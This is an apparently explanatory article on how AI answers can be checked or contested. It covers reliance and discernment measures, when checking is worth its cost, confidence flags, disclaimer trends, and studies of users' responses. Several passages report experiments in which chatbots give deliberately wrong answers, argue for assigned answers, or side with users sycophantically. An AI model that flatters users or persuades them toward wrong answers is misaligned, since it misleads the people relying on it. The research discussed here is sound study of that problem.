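# Designing AI answers so that users can contest them and check them independently

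## What it means to contest or check an AI answer

A wrong answer from a chatbot or AI search tool usually reads as smoothly as a right one, and the person who asked has to decide whether to act on it. Designers can help by attaching a warning to the answer, showing the reasoning behind it, or linking to evidence outside the system. They can also build in *contestability*, which lets people dispute the system's output and have the dispute considered. It is hard to compare studies of whether any of these designs helps people reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones, partly because the studies measure different things under similar names.

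### One answer in four forms

Suppose a student asks a chatbot when applications for a master's programme close, and the chatbot gives the date as 31 March. The university used that date for years but has moved this year's deadline to 15 March, so the answer is wrong. The chatbot could present it in any of these forms:

| Form | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| Bare | Applications close on 31 March. |
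| Flagged | Applications close on 31 March. This date may be out of date, so confirm it before you plan around it. |
| With reasons | Applications close on 31 March. The university has set this deadline at the end of March in each of the past three years. |
| With a source | Applications close on 31 March, according to the university's admissions page (with a link). |

With the bare answer, the student can only judge the date by what she already knows about the university. A *flag* is any signal attached to an answer, or to part of one, that it may be wrong or needs a check. This flag works if it leads her to look up the date. But it doesn't indicate the right date, and the chatbot could just as easily have attached it to a correct one. In that case, the flag would have wasted a few minutes of her time or, worse, led her to reject the correct date.

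When an AI answer includes its reasons, a student can dispute them. If the answer infers the next deadline from three past ones, a student who has heard about the new calendar can point out that past deadlines do not determine the next one. But a student who has not heard about it may well find the answer more convincing with the justification than without it.

The link takes her outside the conversation, but whether it helps depends on which page it opens. If it opens the current admissions page, she sees the correct date, 15 March. If it opens last year's page, where the model got its date, she sees 31 March confirmed and is worse off than before. Only the current page gives her an *independent check*, which is one that is unlikely to repeat the answer's error because it does not share the error's cause.

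### Accepting, checking and challenging

*Reliance* means acting on an AI answer or adopting it as one's own, as when the student writes 31 March in her calendar. *Checking* means seeking evidence or confirmation without offering a rival answer, for example by opening the admissions page or asking the chatbot where the date came from. *Challenging* means saying that the answer is wrong or proposing a correction, as when she objects that a friend told her 15 March. The difference between checking and challenging matters because a challenge often gives the model a rival answer to agree with. Some models tend to agree with the user regardless of the evidence, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*, and may accept a mistaken objection as readily as a sound one.

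People can check an AI answer without challenging it. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes a study of people who searched for information with Google and with generative AI. Many checked whether the chatbot had accurately represented the sources it selected, but almost nobody challenged it or asked for evidence in the conversation. Checking the answer against its source would not have helped the student, because the student's chatbot accurately reported last year's page.

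Contestability research began with decisions that institutions make about people, such as refusing a loan or stopping a benefit, rather than with AI answers. The law and design frameworks for appeals still reflect that origin. Someone who is refused a loan can't change the decision by disbelieving it, so she needs a reviewer with the authority to reverse it. The student can overrule the chatbot by ignoring its answer, but it is hard for her to know that she should, and usually nobody else will look at the answer.

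An answer can still turn into a decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about misleading information from an airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

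### Scepticism, verification and reliance

A larger complaint in the same review is that existing studies often conflate scepticism (an attitude), verification (an action) and reliance (an outcome). Blanchard and colleagues define scepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need verification. Verification is checking the response against one or more other sources, and a person can attempt it without finding the error. Reliance is whether the response affects what the person decides.

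The student who follows the link to last year's page is sceptical and tries to verify the answer, but she misses the error and relies on the answer. Another student might ignore the chatbot because he dislikes chatbots. He avoids the error without verifying anything, and would have rejected a correct date just as quickly. An experiment that recorded only whether each student used 31 March would count her as a failure and him as a success, without showing why their results differed.

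Most experiments record only whether people relied on the AI's answer. In the review's table of 18 studies, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning lowers reliance, the claim that it made people more sceptical or made them check more is usually inferred from the drop in reliance.

There is some evidence that people's doubts about AI answers don't always determine whether they rely on them or check them. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports researchers' finding that people who get news from chatbots and AI search summaries seem to prefer them to clicking on individual stories, even though they know the answers are imperfect. In a survey in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), participants were asked what they always verify. Factual content was named by 68.0% and numbers by 51.6%, and participants repeatedly described checking as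 a standing practice rather than a reaction to distrust. People probably overstate what they "always" do, but the survey still suggests that not every check is a sign of doubt, and that a design may not have to make people distrust an answer before they will check it.

### Overreliance, underreliance and discernment

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour. A programmer who accepts AI-generated code with a security hole has overrelied on the tool, regardless of how she feels about it.

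Counting how often people follow the AI is not enough to find either error. In an example from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023), an AI makes ten yes/no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven of the ten, or 70%. All ten of her decisions are correct if she follows the seven right recommendations, but only four are correct if she follows the three wrong ones and four of the right ones.

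The two cases differ in *discernment*, the share of right answers a user accepts minus the share of wrong answers the user accepts. It is 1 for someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. Misinformation research uses the same measure for news. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), for instance, defines it as the proportion of true headlines that participants believe minus the proportion of false ones. Both shares are necessary because people can reject more false claims by becoming more suspicious of everything. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021), an experiment in Pakistan, found that people who had received one form of training were likely to label both fake and true news as fake, so counting only the fake stories would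 have made the training look successful.

Agreeing with an AI's answer does not always mean relying on it. If the student already believed that the deadline was 31 March, the chatbot did not change her mind, but a study that counts agreement would record her as relying on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies the same restriction to overreliance and underreliance, counting who switched only among cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. This gives better evidence of the AI's influence, but the percentages are based on a smaller, different set of cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of team question answering, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help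 from the AI, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Neither figure is a share of all the AI's right or wrong answers, so neither can be used directly in the calculation that follows.

### From acceptance to accuracy

For yes/no questions, three numbers fix how often users end up right. Let q be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that users accept, and b the share of its wrong answers that users accept. Then:

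**user accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)(1 − b)**

The term q·a covers right answers that users accept, and (1 − q)(1 − b) covers wrong answers that they reject. On a yes/no question, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. Schoeffer and colleagues express the sum of these two terms as correct adherence plus correct overriding.

Now take a warning that makes people a little more reluctant to accept anything.

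| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (a) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answers accepted (b) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Discernment (a − b) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| User accuracy when q = 0.8 | 80% | 74% |
| User accuracy when q = 0.5 | 65% | 65% |

If q is 0.8, the AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly. Without the warning, users accept 72 of the right answers and reject 8 of the wrong ones, for a total of 80 correct decisions. With the warning, they accept 64 and reject 10, for a total of 74, because the warning prevents two errors but causes eight others. A study that measured only overreliance, the share of wrong answers that users accept, would show a drop from 60% to 50% and leave out the eight added errors.

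When q is 0.5, meaning the AI is right half the time, the same warning prevents five errors and causes five, so the harm doesn't appear in the results. At that value the formula reduces to (1 + discernment)/2, and user accuracy can change only if discernment does. An even split is an understandable choice for an experiment because it gives as many wrong answers to observe as right ones, and it measures discernment well. But it is a mistake to treat the accuracy figure from such a study as a forecast for a product that is right far more often.

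The formula also shows that a warning that lowers both a and b improves user accuracy only if b falls by more than q/(1 − q) times as much as a. That multiple is 1 when the AI is right half the time, 4 when it is right 80% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. A warning therefore has to pick out wrong answers more precisely as the AI gets better. In the worked example, a and b fell by the same amount.

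A test with a fairly accurate AI can mislead in the opposite direction, by making designs that merely persuade look helpful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants were right in 66.9% of cases with the fullest display and 61.8% with the bare advice. But those with the fullest display accepted more of both the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and the wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%). Discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, barely rose, from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points. If the acceptance rates had been the same with an AI that was right half the time, the 5.1-point gain in accuracy would have shrunk to 0.6 points. Both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies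 measure reliance, would not count that as appropriate reliance, because users who go along with an accurate system are merely complying with it.

In some experiments, the AI is right much less than half the time. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about minor visual details in films, which their model almost always got wrong. They chose such questions deliberately, because following good advice is sensible and they wanted to rule out that explanation. Their design gives information about b but almost none about a.

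Putting a more realistic q into the formula is therefore a useful test of any experiment that reports a and b, but it assumes that a and b stay the same when q changes, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people came to over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-rely on unreliable automation. Rare errors may also be easier to miss. In the image-labelling experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of their targets when the targets were rarer. If the same is true of wrong answers, an experiment with many errors will make people look more vigilant than they would be with a chatbot that is rarely wrong.

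The formula also does not cover everything a user might do or lose. Rejecting 31 March does not tell the student that the answer is 15 March, so on open questions (1 − b) overstates the benefit of rejection. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could also decline to answer, an option that a yes/no calculation does not include. The formula gives every error the same weight, though missing a deadline is much worse than applying two weeks early. It also leaves out time, which matters if, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes, double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved.

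Long conversations are even harder to assess, because a chatbot's answer may be partly right and its influence may build up over many turns without the user accepting it at any one moment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, or asking whether the user achieved their goal. Accepting and rejecting are still workable categories for a deadline or a medicine dose, but a discernment score for an essay plan or career advice would require someone to decide first which answers were right.

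## When people accept, check or challenge an answer

How many wrong answers users accept depends partly on how often they check. Checking takes time, so nobody verifies every sentence from a chatbot, nor should they. A short calculation shows which answers are worth checking. Experiments suggest that people often accept answers they should have checked, largely because they can't tell how likely an error is.

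### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on the error, and c the cost of the check. Someone who acts without checking loses p·L on average. Someone who checks pays c every time and still loses L when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, for an average of c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is therefore the cheaper policy when

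**p·d·L > c**

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a check has an 80% chance of catching the error. The check is then worth at most 4% of what the error would cost (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). For someone who values her time at $20 an hour, a possible loss of $200 justifies up to $8 of checking, or 24 minutes, and a possible loss of $50 justifies up to $2, or 6 minutes.

A student who asks a chatbot about an application deadline should check the answer even if chatbots rarely get dates wrong, because missing the deadline could delay her by a year and finding the current admissions page takes a minute. For someone who wants a synonym, checking probably isn't worth the effort.

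A quick check can still be a waste of time. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure takes seconds, but if it took the date from last year's page, it may just repeat the date. If she follows a link to that page, she has no chance of catching this error (d = 0), so clicking isn't a worthwhile way to check for it, however large the loss from a wrong date would be.

### Why p and d are hard to estimate

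The student has a fair idea of L and c but much less to go on for p, because a published accuracy figure is an average over other people's questions. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed to name the vehicle that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the other five questions, which were about similar details, such as the colour of a team's uniform. A user could not tell from the vehicle question that its p was close to 1.

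To estimate d, a user has to know how the error arose. For example, checking an admissions page will expose a wrong date that the model made up, but not one that it copied from that page. However, a user who knew how the error arose would already know that the answer was wrong.

People sometimes spend effort on checks that are unlikely to work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Participants who let more of the errors into their final work copied and pasted more and were more likely to skip reading the task at the start. Some of them hesitated over a wrong answer and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still used the answer. These are correlations, and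 the time limits made it hard to finish without the chatbot, so hurry may partly explain both the copying and the errors.

### Wrong advice in place of "I don't know"

People who admit they don't know an answer at least have a reason to look further. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues measured how often people still admitted not knowing the answers to the film questions when they could get answers from an AI, which were almost always wrong.

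Without AI, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in its replication. With AI available, they declined 6% and 3%. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as search summaries do, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

Participants who had AI gave more answers and got fewer right. When nothing was at stake, they answered 9.2% of questions correctly, against 27.5% for participants without AI, so some people who would have reached the right answer alone must have adopted the AI's wrong one. Participants with AI were also more confident, averaging 75.9 on a 100-point scale, against 29.6 for those without it, in the one experiment that asked about confidence.

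Paying for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The third experiment reminded them of this before every question. Its results were as follows, with the share of wrong answers worked out as the remainder:

| Third experiment | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
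|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With payment, participants asked the AI for help on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and they overrode it more often. But under these terms, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and participants with AI fell far short of that. On these averages they would lose about 6 cents a question, compared with half a cent for participants without AI.

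It would be harsh to call this carelessness. If a right answer earned 20 cents more than a wrong one, a person who assumed that the AI was wrong 5% of the time and that a check would catch 80% of errors would conclude that a check was worth less than a cent. The mistake was in the assumed error rate. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. In that case, doing so would often be sensible.

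### Telling right advice from wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people can tell good advice from bad. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants, in which the AI was right about half the time. Participants worked on seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that comes to mind quickly is wrong. In a classic question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents.

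Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their discernment, the difference between these rates, was only 12.9 percentage points.

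People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77.0% with access and 65.3% without, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but stays in charge of the reasoning. The accuracy figures are solid evidence that the wrong answers did harm, because the puzzles that got them were chosen at random. The name is more debatable, because a participant who read the chatbot's justification carefully and was convinced would also have followed the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system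 that is statistically better can be the best choice.

In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%. Discernment, the gap between the rates at which people followed right and wrong answers, was therefore about 35 percentage points, against about 8 in the control group. This is a far better result than a general loss of trust would have produced, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

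### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback on its own in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most cases, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

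In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had originally answered. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

| Last question | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
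| Participant unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Participants who were told the correct answer after each conversation came to rely much less on the adviser that was always wrong. Without this feedback, that adviser was as persuasive as the one that was always right (the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance). Trust was high from the first conversation and mostly fell when people saw evidence of errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the adviser proved itself.

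People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, where they had felt fairly sure of their own answers, the adviser persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they did not use what they noticed to revise their estimate of p for the adviser, and resisting one false claim did not make them more careful with the next.

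The switching rates are probably too high to apply to ordinary use, because most chatbots aren't instructed to win an argument by any means. On the last question of the third experiment, a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17% of participants, compared with 42% for a conversation. The need for feedback is more likely to apply to ordinary use, which provides little of it. As Jones and colleagues note, people tend to ask about things they don't already know. The results of financial or career advice arrive late, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides a chatbot's bad suggestion. Some historical and political questions never get a settled answer.

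### What users do in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on how people respond to answers comes from records of their conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their chats collected.

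In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort these replies into checking, challenging and accepting, where accepting meant moving on without doing either. Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of the replies. In a sample, one human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's checking labels and 92% of its challenging labels, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

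Conversations varied widely around that average. Among those with at least five qualifying replies, the top tenth had rates of 70.6% or more. These high-rate conversations were more common when the user had opened with a request for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than with a writing task (5.2%). One plausible reason is that users often get quick feedback when they try technical advice. If the code fails, they know within seconds and have an error message to send back.

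Users who had just checked or challenged an answer were also 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so at the next opportunity, but most of this gap reflects differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from −2.9 to +7.6 points depending on the method, so there is little sign that checking or challenging one answer leads users to check or challenge the next.

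The wording of an answer barely predicted what the user would do next. Predictions based on features of the answer, such as hedges, disclaimers and links, scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Predictions based on the user's opening topic and intent and the position in the conversation did slightly better, at 0.592. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was about 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting about 4% higher. These are only associations, since models may hedge more on questions where users would have checked or challenged the answer anyway. Still, these results give no reason to expect a few cautious words to change what most people do.

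The answers also gave users little to inspect. Phrases appealing to research, experts or another authority appeared in 31.9% of them, but written-out web addresses appeared in only 1.33%. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the automatic search for these phrases picked up false matches and the published records may have lost some links. But a user who reads "according to official guidance" with no link has to find the guidance herself, which raises c.

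The logs do not include clicks on sources or browsing in other windows, so a user who verified an answer elsewhere and then moved on counts as accepting it. Technion's study of people searching for information suggests that this may be common. The 28.7% is therefore not an estimate of how many answers people verify. Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were right, so their data cannot show whether users checked the answers that needed checking.

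### Does checking lose its point as models improve?

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. If an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the check is worth making when an error would cost more than $50. That threshold rises to $250 at a 1% chance of error and to $2,500 at 0.1%. For many answers, such as restaurant opening hours, people can therefore reasonably stop checking as chatbots become more accurate.

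The threshold can be very high for expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Suppose an expert's day costs $800 and redoing the calculation would catch 80% of errors. With p at 0.02, the possible loss would have to exceed $50,000 to justify redoing it. A cheaper test, such as trying a special case with a known answer, could be worthwhile if the possible loss were much lower.

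Rare errors may also be harder to notice, as the image-labelling experiments suggest. A lower d gives people less reason to check, and it lets more of the remaining errors through when they do. A good record can make those errors more persuasive too. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, where participants got feedback, language models that had been right in all four earlier conversations won 90% of the final disagreements, compared with 55% for models that had been right in half of them. The final advice was wrong about half the time in both groups.

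The person checking an answer can also be wrong. Even an expert's answer key can be incomplete. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their problems left some conventions open, and their grading key accepts the choices the agents made. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found far more serious faults in other physics tests. Physicists reviewed 152 cases from three sets of physics problems in which the official grading had marked GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. The model had made an error in only four. The rest came from faulty questions, reference solutions or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

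The reviewers looked only at questions on which every one of the model's attempts had counted as wrong, and such questions are more likely than most to be defective. Nor was the model close to perfect everywhere. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it averaged 78.7% even after the corrections. But the cases show that the basic rule leaves something out, namely the harm from a check that makes a right answer look wrong. If f is the chance of such a false alarm and G is the loss from rejecting a right answer, a check pays when

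**p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·G > c**

With L = $200, d = 0.8, f = 0.05, G = $100 and p = 0.05, the left side is $8.00 − $4.75, so the check is worth up to $3.25. If p falls to 0.01, the left side is $1.60 − $4.95, which is negative, so even a free check would do more harm than good if the user always believed it over the AI. She can avoid much of that harm by treating a disagreement as a reason to look further instead of as proof that the AI is wrong.

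So the objection holds against checking every answer, but p can differ between answers. Suppose that five of 100 answers are wrong, and that ten carry a flag, including four of the wrong ones. For a flagged answer, p is 0.4, and a $2 check that catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms is worth its price if the possible loss exceeds $6.25. For an unflagged answer, p is about 0.011, and the loss has to exceed $225.

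## Warnings that an answer should not be relied on alone

A warning is most useful when it shows people which answers need checking. Many warnings on chatbot answers don't do this, because some appear under every answer and others depend on the topic or the user. Warnings based on the model's confidence do this better, but they miss errors the model makes confidently, and people disagree about what "confidence" means.

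### Five kinds of flag

The student's chatbot, which wrongly gives 31 March as the application deadline, could flag its answer in any of these ways:

| Flag | What the student sees | What it tells her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "This chatbot can make mistakes" under every answer | The system makes errors | Whether this answer is one of them |
| Confidence label or percentage | "Confidence: 85%" | How sure the system is of the whole answer | What the number measures, and which part is doubtful |
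| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but applications close on 31 March" | This answer is doubtful | How doubtful it is, and often why |
| Highlighting | "31 March" in red | Which words are doubtful | What may be wrong with them, and whether the rest is sound |
| Advice to consult a professional | "Confirm this with the admissions office" | Where to get a better answer | How likely this one is to be wrong |

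Advice to consult someone can help even if the chatbot attaches it to every deadline it gives, because it sends the student to people who know the current deadline. This raises d, the chance that a check catches the error. The other flags can only improve her estimate of p, the chance that the answer is wrong.

A confidence percentage could easily mislead her. If the model took the date from last year's admissions page, its confidence may well be high, because that page does give 31 March. Highlighting has the same weakness, and it can also mark the wrong words. It often marks words to which the model gave a low probability as it generated them, but a low probability may only mean that another wording was about as likely. If "close" and "end" were about equally likely, the display could highlight a harmless verb and leave the wrong date unmarked.

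### How often a flag is right

A warning flag can fail by missing a wrong answer or by marking a right one. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and its flag marks 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |
| All answers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

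The flag is six times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one, yet only 24% of the flagged answers are wrong. This is because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so even a low misfire rate produces more misfires than hits. If h is the share of wrong answers that the flag catches and m is the share of right answers on which it misfires, then:

**odds that a flagged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × h/m**

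In the example, the odds rise from 1:19 to 6:19. A standing disclaimer appears on every answer, so h and m are both 100% and the odds do not change.

The same flag would do worse on a more accurate chatbot. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag 6 of them along with 99 right ones, so fewer than 6% of the flagged answers would be wrong. To keep that figure at 24%, the share of right answers it flags would have to fall from 10% to about 2%.

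The flag in the example is good by current standards. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The flag in the example has an AUROC of about 0.86, if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. On the same assumption, a flag with an AUROC of 0.70 and the same misfire rate would catch only about 29% of errors, or 15 of the 50.

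Good calibration doesn't solve this problem. A model that gave every answer 95% confidence and got 95% right would be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell from its scores which answers to check. Withholding doubtful answers instead of flagging them doesn't help much either. In an example from the same paper, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% this way has to discard more than half of its right answers.

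### Ignored warnings and unmarked errors

Most of the 125 flagged answers are right, so a user who checks them all will usually find nothing wrong. Checking can still be worthwhile, because a flagged answer is about ten times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But after several false alarms in a row, she may doubt that it is worth the effort.

*Alarm fatigue* occurs when people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, raise it as a risk for chatbot disclaimers, but they could not test it because each participant saw only four pieces of advice. There is some reason to expect it, because people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues relied less on a bad adviser once they learned that its answers were wrong, and users who check a flagged answer similarly learn whether the warning was justified.

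Users may trust the 875 unmarked answers more because other answers carry warnings. Misinformation researchers have found an *implied truth effect*, which *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes as greater trust in unlabelled content when labels are present, because people assume that it has passed a fact check. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises an experiment in which labels such as "disputed" made the false headlines that carried them less believable, but made unlabelled false headlines more believable. Labelling some verified headlines as true reduced this problem.

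Some extra trust in unflagged answers is justified. In the example, an unflagged answer has a 2.3% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. But trust can rise too far, and this matters more when the flag misses many errors. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers when there are no flags, but once the chatbot starts flagging, they accept 30% of flagged wrong answers and 80% of unflagged ones.

| | Flagged errors accepted | Unflagged errors accepted | Total accepted, out of 50 |
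|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | – | 30 | 30 |
| Flag that catches 30 errors | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Flag that catches 15 errors | 4.5 | 28 | 32.5 |

With the weaker flag, people accept more wrong answers than they would with no flag at all.

It is still uncertain whether the effect occurs with AI answers. A direct test would compare unflagged answers in a conversation where other answers are flagged with the same answers in a conversation without flags. Bo and colleagues did not make that comparison, and neither did Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) in *When Should I Trust This?*, a much larger study of flags on chatbot answers in which each participant saw only one answer. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirms that labelling text as AI-written makes it seem less accurate, and warns that people may come to trust inaccurate unlabelled text more because they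 assume a human wrote it. But those labels concern who wrote a text, and readers may draw different conclusions from a missing error warning.

### Medical disclaimers in current models

Many AI models now rarely state that they are not qualified to give medical advice when they answer medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions drawn from common web searches. It counted only explicit statements of this kind, not suggestions to see a doctor. They appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from one model, but the averages for 2023 (12.4%) and 2024 (7.5%) fit the same decline.

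The study also reports that the disclaimer rate for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure appears inconsistent with the paper's own breakdown, which averages about 10% across the four 2025 models because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave many disclaimers.

Even when disclaimers were common, they were a poor indicator of risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be serious.

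The best figures for newer models cover only mental health. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 cases, such as a person with panic disorder or chronic insomnia. In 85% of the answers, the model advised consulting a professional, and in 11% it stated that it was not qualified to give medical advice. A language model classified the answers, and the 85% may be too high. In a sample that people also classified, the language model found advice to consult a professional in 85% of answers, while the people found it in 74%.

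How often the statement about qualifications appeared varied widely between models. It appeared in fewer than 2% of answers from 21 of the 41 models, but in 91% of answers from Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never included it, but advised patients and caregivers to consult a professional almost every time. Both studies used the developers' programming interfaces, so they do not count any notice that a chat app displays around the answer.

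The models gave this advice in 95% of answers when a patient or caregiver described the case, and in 66% when a clinician described the same case. Advice that appears in 95% of answers hardly helps users identify the wrong ones. If 5% of all answers were wrong and every wrong answer included the advice, 5.3% of the answers with the advice would be wrong.

Seeing a professional is still often the best check available, but advice to see one should not replace information that the patient could use. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked the models for recommendations without mentioning medication, the drug came up in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. A patient who has heard of the drug can look it up and ask a doctor about it.

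### Do standing warnings change judgments?

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested banners that stayed on screen throughout a live chat. The 2,610 participants talked about a real personal conflict to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no banner, and another saw a notice that the chatbot was AI. The other two groups saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version added that this could harm relationships and well-being.

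The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The warnings about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

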